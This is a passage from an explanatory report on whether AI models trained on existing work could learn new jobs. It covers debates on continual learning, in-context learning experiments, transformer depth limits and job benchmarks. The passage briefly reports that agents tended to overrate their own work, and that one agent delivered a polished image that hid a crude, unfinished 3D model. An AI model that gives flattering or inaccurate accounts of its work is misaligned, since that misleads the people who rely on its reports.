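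Amodei accepts that there is a puzzle here but guesses that it doesn't matter. In the interview he points out that a network starts as random numbers, whereas evolution has given a newborn's brain much of its structure. He places pretraining somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning, and in-context learning between long-term and short-term human learning. Patel replies that the genome, at 3 gigabytes by his count, is too small to hold anything like the contents of a leading model, which takes up terabytes. He thinks it more likely that evolution found good settings and goals for learning. If so, people mainly inherit a better way of learning, which is what Sutton believes the models are missing.

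Patel's other reply, which bears more directly on jobs, is that evolution can't explain why models need so much data for each further skill after pretraining. An educated person doesn't need a hundred teachers to learn another programming language, but by his account developers use at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want a model to have. A student may work through a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in RL may attempt it hundreds or thousands of times.

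Larger models do need less data, as Bricken said, and Patel's rough figures leave room for growth: about 5 trillion weights in a leading model against 100 trillion connections in a brain. To estimate how much growth could help, he uses a scaling law, a fitted formula for how a model's error falls as its size and training data increase. The version published in 2022 with Chinchilla, a DeepMind model, is

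error = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and E, A and B are constants. When a developer splits a fixed computing budget between size and data in the best way, the size term A/N^0.34 comes out at 0.28/0.34, or about 0.82, of the data term B/D^0.28. An infinitely large network would remove the size term altogether. The data term could then grow by a factor of 1.82 without raising the error, which would let the developer cut the data by a factor of

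1.82^(1/0.28) ≈ 8.5

Patel rounds this to ten. If the formula holds that far, making models larger could not make up a difference of thousands, let alone a million. That is a long extrapolation, because DeepMind fitted the formula to models much smaller than today's.

The formula describes learning during pretraining, but an employer cares more about how quickly the finished model learns from its context, where models come much closer to human efficiency. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes models that pick up a new pattern or writing style from a handful of demonstrations, often about as efficiently as people. Since developers pay for training only once, needing so much training data doesn't by itself prevent a model from doing a job. It becomes an obstacle when the job depends on experience that is too scarce to train on and too extensive or too hard to put into words for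 the context window.

### Patel's dilemma and the ways out of it

In December 2025 Patel argued that the need for RL environments poses a dilemma for people who expect AGI within a few years and also have high hopes for the current scale-up of RL. If models will soon direct their own learning on the job, he argued, it is pointless to train them in advance to use Excel and web browsers, and if they won't, AGI is not close. By AGI he means, roughly, a system that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.

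The two cases cover every possibility only if the ability to learn on the job is all or nothing. Patel expects it to develop gradually. In the same essay, he predicts that AI companies will probably release something they call continual learning in 2026, and that reaching the human level may take another five to ten years. In the meantime, models might learn on the job but more slowly or less reliably than people. Training in advance would still be useful then, and the models might be able to do many jobs.

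Training in advance would still be useful if models could learn on the job. Patel accepts that it is more efficient to teach browsers and other standard tools once, but thinks people underrate how much of a job is specific to one company. He describes a dinner where a biologist talked about deciding whether dots on her slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell, or only looked like them. An AI researcher answered that image classification is a textbook problem and that "we could easily train for that". Patel agrees that somebody could, but says it isn't worth building a training process for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the lab's next small task. Even so, a model that could learn the lab's slides would do better if it already knew biology.

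Training in advance might even be how models come to learn on the job, as Amodei hopes. By June 2026 Patel had accepted a version of this. He wrote that RL in simulated tasks produces an agent that can explore an unfamiliar problem, try different strategies and recover from failure. Such an agent is competent enough to start real work, where it could gather experience that later methods would let it learn from. This largely undermines the claim that training on simulated tasks is pointless if on-the-job learning is coming.

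The other half of the dilemma fails if AI can automate AI research before it can learn as people do, because the automated researchers could then look for the missing learning method. In December 2025 Patel called this "super implausible", because people had failed to find such a method in most of a century and the automated researchers would lack learning abilities that children have. He also argued that automating AI research doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so companies that teach models this skill must expect them to remain poor at learning on the job. That inference is doubtful, since a company may teach slide-making simply because customers will pay for it.

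Patel has since changed his mind about this route. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), he expects automated AI research to produce superintelligence by 2030. He was swayed most by mathematics, where models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions with a million-dollar prize each, without being able to open up new fields of enquiry. He thinks AI research suits them even better, because success there means measurably improving a model. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* also allows for the possibility that AI could match people at AI research while generalising less well and learning less efficiently, since it could draw on the vast amount people have written about transformers.

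Patel now thinks general automation could be only a few years away even if models lack human-like learning. This view avoids the dilemma, but it gives little support to the idea that scaled-up transformers could do every existing job as they are. The automated researchers would supply a new method, and the systems that then did the jobs could probably learn new ones too.

### Where existing and new jobs stop being different

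Patel wrote in December 2025 that workers do a hundred things a day that require judgement and knowledge gained on the job, and that these vary by person and by day. If every existing job is like this, any system that could do them all would already have some ability to adapt, so the line between existing and new jobs does not separate what AI can do from what it can't. A model would fail at the biologist's slides, as it would at much of an unknown future occupation, because it had never trained on anything close enough.

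The ability to learn on the job might still be limited. The editor has to learn one man's taste and the biologist one lab's slides, but these are familiar tasks in a new setting. Neither requires a concept that was absent from training, as search-engine optimisation would have been for a system trained in 1985. A system could perhaps learn well enough for nearly all existing jobs and still be unable to do an occupation built on new concepts. If Patel's argument is right, a machine needs some ability to learn in order to do every existing job, but that ability might not extend to new ones.

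Some jobs may also differ from the editor's. In December Patel said that a fixed set of skills could not automate even a single job, but by June 2026 he was more cautious. He wrote that how much unfamiliar thinking a job requires is "more a question about the nature of different jobs", and that some jobs, such as bank teller and travel agent, were predictable enough for older technology to automate. He accepted that developers can profitably train models on the common tasks of accountants and analysts, even if the models learn inefficiently. But he counted software engineering among the jobs that involve problems far from the training data every day, and said he would bet on more demand for human software engineers in 2028 than in 2026. Amodei sees software engineering as the clearest case where lack of on-the-job learning is not holding models back. The bet wouldn't settle their disagreement,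 because even if models did all of today's programming tasks, engineers could move on to work that doesn't exist yet and demand for them could still rise.

Patel's forecast of superintelligence has not changed his view of present models. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, from 24 November 2026, he says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". This is one employer's judgement of one job, but if it is correct, a model can now produce mathematics that no person had managed but still can't do an ordinary existing job.

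## The view that larger models will also learn new things, and the main argument against it

Dario Amodei expects more of the same training to produce the learning ability that Patel finds missing. He told Patel in February 2026 that he still held a hypothesis from 2017 that clever new techniques matter very little compared with computing power, the amount and breadth of the data, the length of training, an objective that a system can keep improving at as it grows, and some care to keep the calculations stable. His list doesn't include a special mechanism for learning new jobs. If he is right, models that can do every existing job but can't adapt to new ones will exist only temporarily, if at all, because the training that enables them to do existing jobs will also enable them to adapt.

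### How breadth might lead to generality

Amodei's main evidence comes from early language models. He remembers that GPT-1 was trained on roughly a billion words of fiction, and that models trained on such narrow collections were poor at predicting other kinds of text. GPT-2 was trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it began to generalise. Amodei recalls giving a model the sizes and prices of some houses and watching it continue the pattern. It was in effect doing a crude linear regression (fitting a straight line to data), although it had never seen that exact problem.

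He thinks RL is now repeating this history. Developers started with maths competitions, went on to programming and are adding many other kinds of task. Companies have reported that maths scores rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points, and Amodei said Anthropic sees this pattern across a wide variety of RL tasks. These results are good evidence that RL keeps improving models at the kinds of task it trains them on, but much weaker evidence that the improvement extends to other kinds, which new jobs would require.

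In this account, RL environments have a different purpose from the one Douglas and Bricken gave them. Amodei said the goal is to give the model enough variety to generalise, not to teach it every skill, just as pretraining never aimed to show it every possible sentence. An outsider can't tell from the labs' spending which view is right, since labs would need many varied environments under either view.

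Amodei also relies on in-context learning, which he likens to human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". He compares a million tokens to days of human learning, which is fair as a measure of reading but doesn't show whether a model learns as much from the text as a person would.

Patel objected that context windows grew from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023 but then stayed in roughly the same range for two years, and that people find models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei suggested that models get worse when developers train them on shorter contexts than they later let customers use. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* reports a much faster trend than Patel's, with context lengths growing thirtyfold a year and leading models getting much better at using them. Very long contexts could still remain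 slow and expensive without a lot of progress in hardware and algorithms. *When Memories Get Good* goes further than Amodei and argues that context and stored memories can replace changes to the weights for most practical purposes.

### Amodei's odds and his remaining doubt

Amodei's forecasts are about a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for AI that has the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners and can use a computer the way office workers do. He gave it a 90% chance of arriving within ten years. About half of the remaining 10% was for disruptions, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. He also had a hunch, at the same even odds he gave for Patel's video editor, that it would arrive in one to three years, so by February 2029 at the latest.

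These odds allow for new learning methods as well as scaling. Amodei said that broad training and in-context learning might be enough, though he didn't know for sure, and that they would get most of the way in any case. He added that Anthropic was also working on continual learning and had a good chance of solving it within a year or two. If a new learning method made his forecast come true, that wouldn't show that present methods were enough, and he gave no probability that they are.

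The other half of the 10% was for tasks whose results are hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel. He was almost certain that models would master these too, because he already saw skills carry over from tasks software can check to tasks it can't. Patel replied that people are good at both kinds, so the emphasis on checking suggests that models don't generalise as people do. Amodei answered that the skills might carry over only partially, in which case models would do everything that can be checked and only some of the rest.

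This doubt matters more for new jobs than for existing ones, because a new job has no graders yet. A model starting in one would depend on the carry-over that Amodei is least sure of.

### When in-context learning reaches beyond the training tasks

Small transformers trained on artificial tasks offer a partial check on Amodei's hypothesis, because the experimenter knows exactly what the training left out. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, used tasks in which a hidden rule turns ten numbers into one. The rule multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient and adds up the results:

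y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

A ten-layer transformer received up to 50 examples produced by the same rule and had to predict the next y. It never saw the rule's coefficients, and its weights stayed fixed during the test, so it had to work out the rule from the examples.

The ten coefficients of a rule define an arrow in ten-dimensional space. Goddard and colleagues gave all the arrows the same length, so their tips form a sphere, and each point on it is a different task. They trained twelve models, each on the arrows within a certain angle of one fixed direction. The smallest angle was 15° and the largest was 180°, which covers the whole sphere. They tested each model on arrows from the whole sphere.

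Models trained on angles below about 120° did well on new tasks inside their training region but worse outside it. Models trained on larger angles had low error everywhere, even for arrows pointing almost directly away from the centre of the training region. A transformer can therefore learn a general procedure from an incomplete set of tasks, and it does so fairly suddenly once the set is varied enough.

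However, the set still covered most of the possible directions. In ten dimensions, the region within 120° of a given direction makes up about 94% of the sphere. In three dimensions it makes up 75%, and the threshold stayed near 120°. Random noise in the examples raised the threshold to about 135°. Nobody knows how to measure the variety of human work in this way, but if jobs behaved like these arrows, a developer would have to train a model on most kinds of work before it could do the rest.

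Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models to separate the effect of the variety of training tasks from that of their number, which ranged from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on few tasks memorised them and failed even on new tasks from the same region. Models trained on many similar tasks could handle new ones inside the region but not outside it, and only training on many varied tasks produced general ability. This supports Amodei's emphasis on breadth, since more practice at the same kind of work would not have been enough. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a similar threshold in training task diversity that doesn't depend on the test tasks.

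Specialising also has advantages. Within their own region, narrowly trained models needed fewer examples than ordinary least squares, the standard general method for finding such a rule. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) presents a theory of when a transformer switches from the general solution to a specialised one. If the training tasks are diverse enough, the transformer learns the general solution first, and further training later replaces it with one fitted to those tasks. The more diverse the tasks, the longer the general solution lasts. If large models behaved like this simplified one, heavy training on existing jobs could make them better at those jobs and worse at learning others.

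Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, prove a limit on which new tasks a simplified one-layer transformer can handle. If some of its training tasks vary from north to south and others from east to west, the trained model can handle an unseen task that points north-east, but not one that points up. Its error grows with the angle between the new task and the plane of the training tasks.

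A new job that mixes familiar skills is like the north-east task, and a job that needs a concept absent from training is like the one that points up. Transformers may fail even at a job that only mixes familiar skills. In the experiment by Goddard and colleagues, even the narrowest region contained arrows that together span all ten dimensions, yet the models trained on narrow regions did badly outside them. Goddard and colleagues also cite experiments in which transformers failed on tasks at right angles to everything in training.

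Language models are vastly larger than these networks and train on far more varied material, so the experiments can't show where language models' limits lie. The experiments do show that broad training can produce an ability to learn, and that the training tasks can limit what that ability covers. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that large models have a similar limit, because in-context learning probably recombines and adapts representations a model already has.

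### Imitating a learner

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in March 2026 that a transformer with fixed weights can't get far past this boundary, however much text it has in its context. He thinks people often mistake continual learning for a memory problem that longer context windows and better notes would solve. He uses the term to mean building new knowledge on top of other new knowledge for years, as a 15-year-old does to become a leading expert by 35, and he thinks no set of notes could replace those twenty years. He expects that human geniuses sealed inside a virtual world for a century would emerge with entirely new sciences, and he doesn't think language models would.

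The argument begins with what a transformer can learn by imitation. Byrnes's example is the deep Q-network, a 2013 system that learned to play Atari games by trial and error. Suppose a developer trains a transformer to predict the moves of such a network as the network improves at Breakout over a million steps. The developer then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it continue the game, making each move it predicts the network would make.

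The original network would have kept improving, because its software changes its weights in response to the score. The transformer has no such software and can change only its activations, the temporary numbers it computes on each pass. To keep improving in the same way, it would have to use those activations to simulate a second network, and the rule that updates that network's weights, for millions of steps. Byrnes considers this impossible in practice. He expects the transformer to play about as well as the network did in the training record and not to discover strategies beyond those in the record.

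With unlimited computing power, a perfect imitator could search all possible programs until it found the network's own learning program, and then run it. A transformer can only find the closest match among what its layers can compute. Byrnes concludes that the practical way to get the results of millions of learning steps is to run software that actually changes the weights.

He applies this to people as well. A language model may be good at imitating Joe both as he is today and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, because its training data contains text by people in both states. It doesn't follow that the model can do the learning that took Joe from one state to the other. If a field is missing from the data, there is no text by people who have learned it for the model to imitate, so the model would have to do the learning itself.

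Byrnes grants that in-context learning can imitate a small number of weight updates, so a model might match what people can learn in a minute. Some researchers claim to have gone much further by training transformers on the complete learning histories of other systems. Byrnes replies that these transformers may have learned good moves from those systems without learning how to learn. Someone who watches a friend spend an hour working out how to beat a difficult video game opponent can then win in five minutes, but has only learned the friend's trick. A better test would be to cut off the training record before the original system reaches its best play, then check whether the transformer learns to play better than anything in the record. Byrnes hasn't seen such a result.

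The point about imitation doesn't fully answer Amodei, because his hope rests largely on RL, which rewards results and doesn't require a model to copy anyone. Byrnes thinks his conclusion covers RL too, since no reward can teach a network to do something its layers can't compute. The argument is therefore about the transformer's design, and its strength depends on how much a transformer with fixed weights can work out while it runs.

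### A model that has never met linear algebra

Byrnes tests this with a thought experiment about linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors (lists of numbers) and matrices (tables of numbers that transform one vector into another). A developer trains a language model from scratch on data that excludes the subject and everything derived from it. The developer then puts one or more linear algebra textbooks into the finished model's context window and asks difficult questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes strongly predicts that the model will fail.

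The difficulty is that the ideas depend on each other. A textbook may explain that performing a certain row operation on a matrix has the same effect as multiplying it by an elementary matrix. A reader who doesn't know what a matrix or a row operation is can't understand that sentence, and the definitions of those terms use other terms that are just as unfamiliar. Basis, rank, determinant and eigenvector also depend on earlier ideas.

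To write the first token of an answer, the model has to make sense of the whole textbook in one forward pass. It writes the second token with the same weights, so the textbook is as unfamiliar as before. In Byrnes's view, any notes the model has added to the context window only make the textbook longer, and the model must understand the longer textbook in a single pass too.

A student with the same books would make slow progress at first, but her brain would change as she worked. After a few weeks, she would begin to understand sentences that had meant nothing to her, and each one would help her understand the next. Her notes would help her because she had changed since writing them. On the first day, the same notes would have saved her little time, since they would have been just another textbook.

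Byrnes thinks the behaviour of real models fits his theory. AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on pretraining data, which makes sense if models get their understanding mainly from pretraining. Some people doing very original work report that models get confused and fall back on familiar ideas. Models also seem to have more trouble with a company's private code when it has many interconnected quirks that appear nowhere on the internet. These observations are consistent with his theory, but also with other explanations. Better data would be worth buying even if models could also learn from context, and a model might fail on unusual code because it is bad at finding the relevant lines in a long document.

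### How many steps a transformer can take in a row

A transformer with D layers processes each token in D sequential steps. Each new token depends on the tokens before it, so a model that writes T tokens can carry out a chain of up to T × D steps. For example, a 28-layer model that writes 10,000 tokens can carry out up to 280,000 steps. If this were the only constraint, a model could take as many steps as it needed by writing more.

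However, little information can pass from the end of one token's computation to the start of the next. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, describe two routes for it. One is the token itself, which the software feeds back into the first layer. A choice among 151,936 possible tokens, the vocabulary of one 28-layer design, carries at most

log₂ 151,936 ≈ 17 bits.

In that design, the top layer outputs a list of 2,048 numbers. At 16 bits each, the list holds 32,768 bits, about 1,900 times as much as a token, and the network discards it once the software has chosen the token.

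The other route is the large store of intermediate results for earlier tokens, but information in it can only move to higher layers. When the model works on later tokens, a result from layer 20 is available to layer 21 and above, but never to layer 5. *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes the same restriction. If a model needs 20 of its 28 layers to form an idea of what a matrix is, later tokens can use that idea only in their last eight layers, unless the model puts it into words and reads them starting from the first layer.

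The restriction lets developers train the network on all the tokens of a text at once. Removing it makes training harder but brings some benefit. Wang and colleagues built models with a billion weights that feed the top layer's result back into the first layer along with the token. These models matched or came close to ordinary transformers trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens, and they sometimes needed less written reasoning. The restriction therefore reduces performance moderately on the standard tests they used, such as school mathematics and short programming problems. None of those tests required a model to learn a new field from its context.

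Larger models do not gain much depth. Researchers at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, count the longest chain of elementary operations, such as additions and multiplications, between one token and the next. They find at most 4,490 for the smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family, which has a billion weights, and 11,662 for the largest, which has 27 billion. Multiplying the number of weights by 27 thus made the chain only 2.6 times as long. According to Redwood Research's *an operationalization of opaque serial depth*, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000, and depth has grown little in recent years. For a standard transformer, the number is roughly

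layers × (4 × log₂ width + log₂ context length + 17),

where width is the number of values in each token's list and the logarithms are rounded up. A network with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a context of a million tokens gets 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. With 30 million tokens, it gets 9,800. A model whose window grew at Epoch AI's rate for a year would have thirty times as much to read and about 5% more depth to read it with. If Byrnes has identified the right bottleneck, longer windows and larger networks will hardly widen it, and developers must rely on written reasoning or change the design.

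### Whether written notes get around the limit

Byrnes's critics think written reasoning can be enough for a model to learn new things. Suppose a model works out in its upper layers what a matrix does and writes that it is a recipe for stretching and turning arrows. Because every word of this note is familiar, the lower layers might quickly turn it into a usable idea on later passes, and the layers above could start from that idea. The stored results for the note would then have much the same effect as a change to the weights. The model could add a note for the next idea and look up whichever notes it needed.

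Byrnes answers that a good textbook already contains such explanations. He argues that if the subject takes more steps to understand than one pass allows, no text can overcome that limit, whether a professor or the model wrote it.

Byrnes's argument depends largely on whether each idea needs all the earlier ones. Suppose that building one new idea on another takes ten layers. A network with 100 layers could then build a chain of ten ideas in one pass, and it could not handle a subject with a longer chain of prerequisites. But some explanations shorten the chain. Although textbooks usually introduce eigenvectors after several chapters, an eigenvector can be explained as an arrow that a matrix stretches without turning, which requires only one new idea. That explanation is enough to recognise an eigenvector, though probably not to solve a hard problem that also involves rank, bases and determinants.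 A model might still solve such a problem if it could work with two or three of these ideas at a time and write down each result. The layer count alone doesn't rule this out, so Byrnes's argument also needs the premise that no series of notes could divide the subject into small enough pieces.

The critics add that RL could train a model to write such notes by rewarding explanations that suit the model's lower layers, including analogies that would mean little to a person. It could also teach a model to notice that it hasn't understood a passage and to try another explanation. The longer the tasks in training, the more a model gains from learning something early and using it later. The critic who develops this reply most fully concedes that present models are bad at such learning and would fail the linear algebra test. He also concedes that RL is an inefficient way to teach it, and that developers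 may end up using a method designed for the purpose. He claims only that continued scaling could plausibly be enough.

Theory gives this reply limited support. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) notes that a transformer that writes intermediate tokens can in principle carry out any computation, given enough steps. Byrnes accepts this but finds it irrelevant, since a system can follow instructions mechanically without understanding what they achieve. Training may also fail to find a solution that exists. When Altabaa and colleagues tested seven theories of what transformers can do in a single pass, the theories were right much more often about which tasks would be hard than about which would be easy. For example, several of the theories class it as easy to tell whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, but small transformers couldn't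 even fit their training data on this task.

The same study gives a reason for caution about Byrnes's side. Some of the theories wrongly classed tasks as hard because they left out a feature of real transformers. For example, theories in which attention can pick out only one earlier token at a time implied that a transformer couldn't tell whether most digits in a string are ones, but the trained networks learned to do it. Byrnes's picture of a model that must understand a whole subject afresh for every token is also a simplification, and it may leave out ways a model could divide the work between passes.

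Critics also reply that a system could automate AI research without being able to learn anything as deep as linear algebra from its context, because the fields that AI research draws on, such as statistics and machine learning, already have well-developed concepts. The same holds for existing jobs in general, because their concepts are mostly in the training data, apart from those that one workplace has invented for itself.

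Byrnes seems to agree with much of this. He doesn't think a model needs to learn anything new to complete a programming task that takes a person eight hours. A person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a century of reading day and night, could do such a task by combining things they already knew. So success at long tasks isn't evidence against his argument, as long as the tasks use familiar concepts.

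### What each side would expect to see

Byrnes expects a model with fixed weights to fail the linear algebra test whatever its size, the length of its context window or the quality of the textbooks. He thinks it would fail even with the notes that Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann made while developing the subject in the nineteenth century. His critics also expect present models to fail, so a failure today would not show who is right. They disagree with him about later models trained with much more RL on long tasks. Amodei didn't discuss the experiment, but his hypothesis implies that results should improve as training becomes broader and context windows longer. If an ordinary transformer learned the subject from its context well enough to extend it, Byrnes would be wrong about the central point.

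In mathematics, Byrnes would expect models to solve very hard problems with existing concepts but to have much more trouble inventing useful new ones. Patel reported in November 2026 that models had solved a Millennium Prize problem but could not open up new fields, which fits this expectation. The same result would also appear if Amodei were right and models were still partway there, because people open up new fields far less often than they solve problems.

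Amodei would expect a model that has read a company's documents to be about as useful in ordinary work as an employee who knows them. Byrnes would expect this only where the documents describe familiar kinds of things. He would expect a model to have little trouble at a firm with thousands of unusual customers, because it can look each one up, but a lot of trouble at a firm whose engineers have spent ten years developing their own ideas, each building on earlier ones, even if they have written everything down.

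Byrnes's argument applies to models whose weights stay fixed in use, like the one considered in this report. He says it does not show that language models are stupid or that they can't scale to superintelligence. It also doesn't rule out a system that can change its weights, for instance by retraining on its own work. He doubts that such retraining would get far, but he treats that as a separate question, and he expects somebody to invent real continual learning eventually.

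Byrnes's argument gives a reason why such models might be able to do every existing job but not adapt to new ones. Pretraining could supply the concepts of every existing job, while the fixed number of layers limited how many new concepts a model could build on top of them. But this limit would exclude only new jobs that require many new concepts, each building on the last. To understand what a search-engine optimiser does, a model trained on a complete record of 1985 would have to learn that a web page is a document on a distant computer, that pages contain links to other pages, that a program sorts pages in answer to a question, and that the program favours pages with many links. That is only about four layers of new concepts, and each can be explained in a sentence or two in terms that were familiar in 1985, so the model could probably understand the job even if Byrnes is right. It would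 be more likely to struggle in an occupation whose members had to master a new science first.

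## How well current systems do existing jobs

Researchers have mostly tested models on smaller pieces of work rather than whole jobs, such as a report, a freelance project or a change to a program. Models now do some of these as well as experienced professionals and fail at most of the others. Testing a model in a whole job would mean using it for months alongside a professional and comparing the results.

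### Office tasks and freelance projects

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) compares models with professionals on ordinary office work. It covers 44 mostly digital occupations with high total pay, including film editors, compliance officers and estate agents, from the nine largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and an expert's finished product, such as a document or spreadsheet. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's product with the human one without being told which was which.

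In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of these comparisons with experts' work. By February 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*). Two equally good experts who tied 14% of the time would each score 57%, so the model was well past parity. It won more than twice as often as it lost.

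More recent scores come from Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which rates models against one another. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margin of error is about 26 points, so the three are practically tied. The leaderboard includes no human work, so it can't show how far models have moved ahead of people since February. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reset the scale in September, so these ratings can't be compared with older ones.

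*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a much harder test. It contains 240 projects, most of which freelancers had sold through the online marketplace Upwork. They include animated advertisements, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers a mean of 28.9 hours and a median of 11.5, and cost $633 on average. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

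The best agent passed 2.5% of the projects when the test came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported pass rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have released stronger models since, so the best score today is probably higher.

Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. At that limit, each acceptable result would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The actual cost is lower because many attempts cost less than $150. A client would also have to find the acceptable results among the rest.

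### Why one test gave 74% and another 4%

In February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro's score on GDPval was 74%, while the best score on the Remote Labor Index was 4%. The index's freelance projects take people about four times as long as GDPval's tasks, but length explains little of the difference. The Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the index's projects that had taken people longer. Brand and Burnham also describe APEX-Agents, whose tasks come from investment banking, consulting and corporate law and take an expert only two hours on average. The best score there was 30%, although its designers had deliberately made the tasks hard for models.

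The kind of product matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing tasks, delivered as text or Microsoft Office files, while most Remote Labor Index projects produce visual or audio work. An agent may have to build a three-dimensional model of a ring, render it in two colours of gold and notice that the prongs look poorly made. Language models have been trained far more on text than on using design programs. The models tested in July still could not transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours.

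The test's set-up partly explains the low score. Agents worked on Linux computers, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, and in the first round they had only an hour per project. The organisers later installed more than 30 professional programs and allowed 24 hours. But Opus 4.5 had a better set-up and more time when it scored 4%, so these faults explain only some of the failures.

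The newest models also get very different scores on different tests of computer work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs and gives credit for partly finished tasks. It reports 41.4% on AutomationBench, which it lists under professional work, up from 18.1% for OpenAI's previous model. A single figure for the share of work that AI can do would therefore depend heavily on the mix of tasks and would soon be out of date.

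GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both leave out much of what a task involves when it is part of a job. Models get all the information they need at the start, and they never have to ask a colleague or find out what the client really wants. GDPval excludes work that requires extensive unwritten knowledge, a company's own software or conversation with other people. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when the request gave them less context. The Remote Labor Index excludes teamwork, contact with clients and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores would show only that professionals could delegate more tasks, while still planning the work and checking the results themselves.

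Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI that could do all current remote work "without overfitting" would probably share many of people's general cognitive skills, and could therefore do new jobs as they arose. Overfitting means doing well on familiar examples but poorly on different ones. This condition assumes away the main difficulty, which is that a model that learned every existing job from examples might be overfitted to today's work.

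### Time horizons and jobs with many steps

METR measures the length of tasks a model can complete, where length is the time a skilled person would take. It gives the model tasks for which that time is known or estimated, then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it gives an 80% chance. The model itself may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

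Most of the tasks come from software engineering and research. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's data, lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours). METR's estimate for Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, was about 12 hours. The 80% horizon of the Mythos preview was just over three hours.

These figures are now old. As of October 2026, METR had last updated *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on 8 May, according to Metavert, and it doesn't measure every new model. METR is also running out of hard tasks. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged in January that the latest models failed relatively few tasks even in the enlarged set, and its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated. When a model succeeds at almost every task, the fitted curve is a guess about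 where it would start to fail.

METR's figures also don't apply to other occupations. If models fail at short design projects as often as at long ones, a 12-hour horizon in software doesn't mean that a model can do 12 hours of an architect's work.

One reason long tasks can be harder is that errors add up. Suppose closing a company's monthly accounts takes 20 steps, each of which uses the result of the one before. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and never notices a mistake, it gets the whole job right with probability

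0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%.

At 95% per step, the result is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%.

An error rate that seems harmless in a single task makes the model useless for the whole job.

Now suppose that something checks each step, catches a share c of the wrong results, never rejects a right one, and makes the model repeat the step until the result passes. If the model gets a step right with probability p on each attempt, the step ends up right with probability

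p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)).

| Success per step | No check | Check catches half of errors | Check catches nine in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 90% | 98% |
| 95% | 36% | 59% | 90% |

A model with 95% accuracy and a good check would finish the job correctly more often than one with 99% accuracy and no check. Real models benefit from checking. When Patwardhan and colleagues told GPT-5 to inspect its work carefully, the share of runs in which it looked at images of its own files rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate on GDPval rose by five percentage points. Because agents tended to overrate their own work, the Center for AI Safety had a second agent criticise each project as a demanding client would, which also improved the results.

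Checking the work is difficult because it requires some of the same skills as doing it. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture was meant to show was crude and unfinished. A judge could discover this only by opening the model in the right program. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, whereas people accepted 6.25%. The automated judge must have rejected between 81% and 88% of the unacceptable projects, but there were so many of these that about two-thirds or more of the projects it accepted were bad.

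The table also assumes that errors are independent. In a real job, many errors come from misunderstandings, which a model repeats whenever the same situation comes up. A second copy of the model may share the misunderstanding and approve the result. Even if a check catches the error, a model with fixed weights needs a reminder in its context window each time, whereas a bookkeeper who has twice been corrected for recording a client's deposit as income will probably get it right the third time.

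### More code from the same programmers

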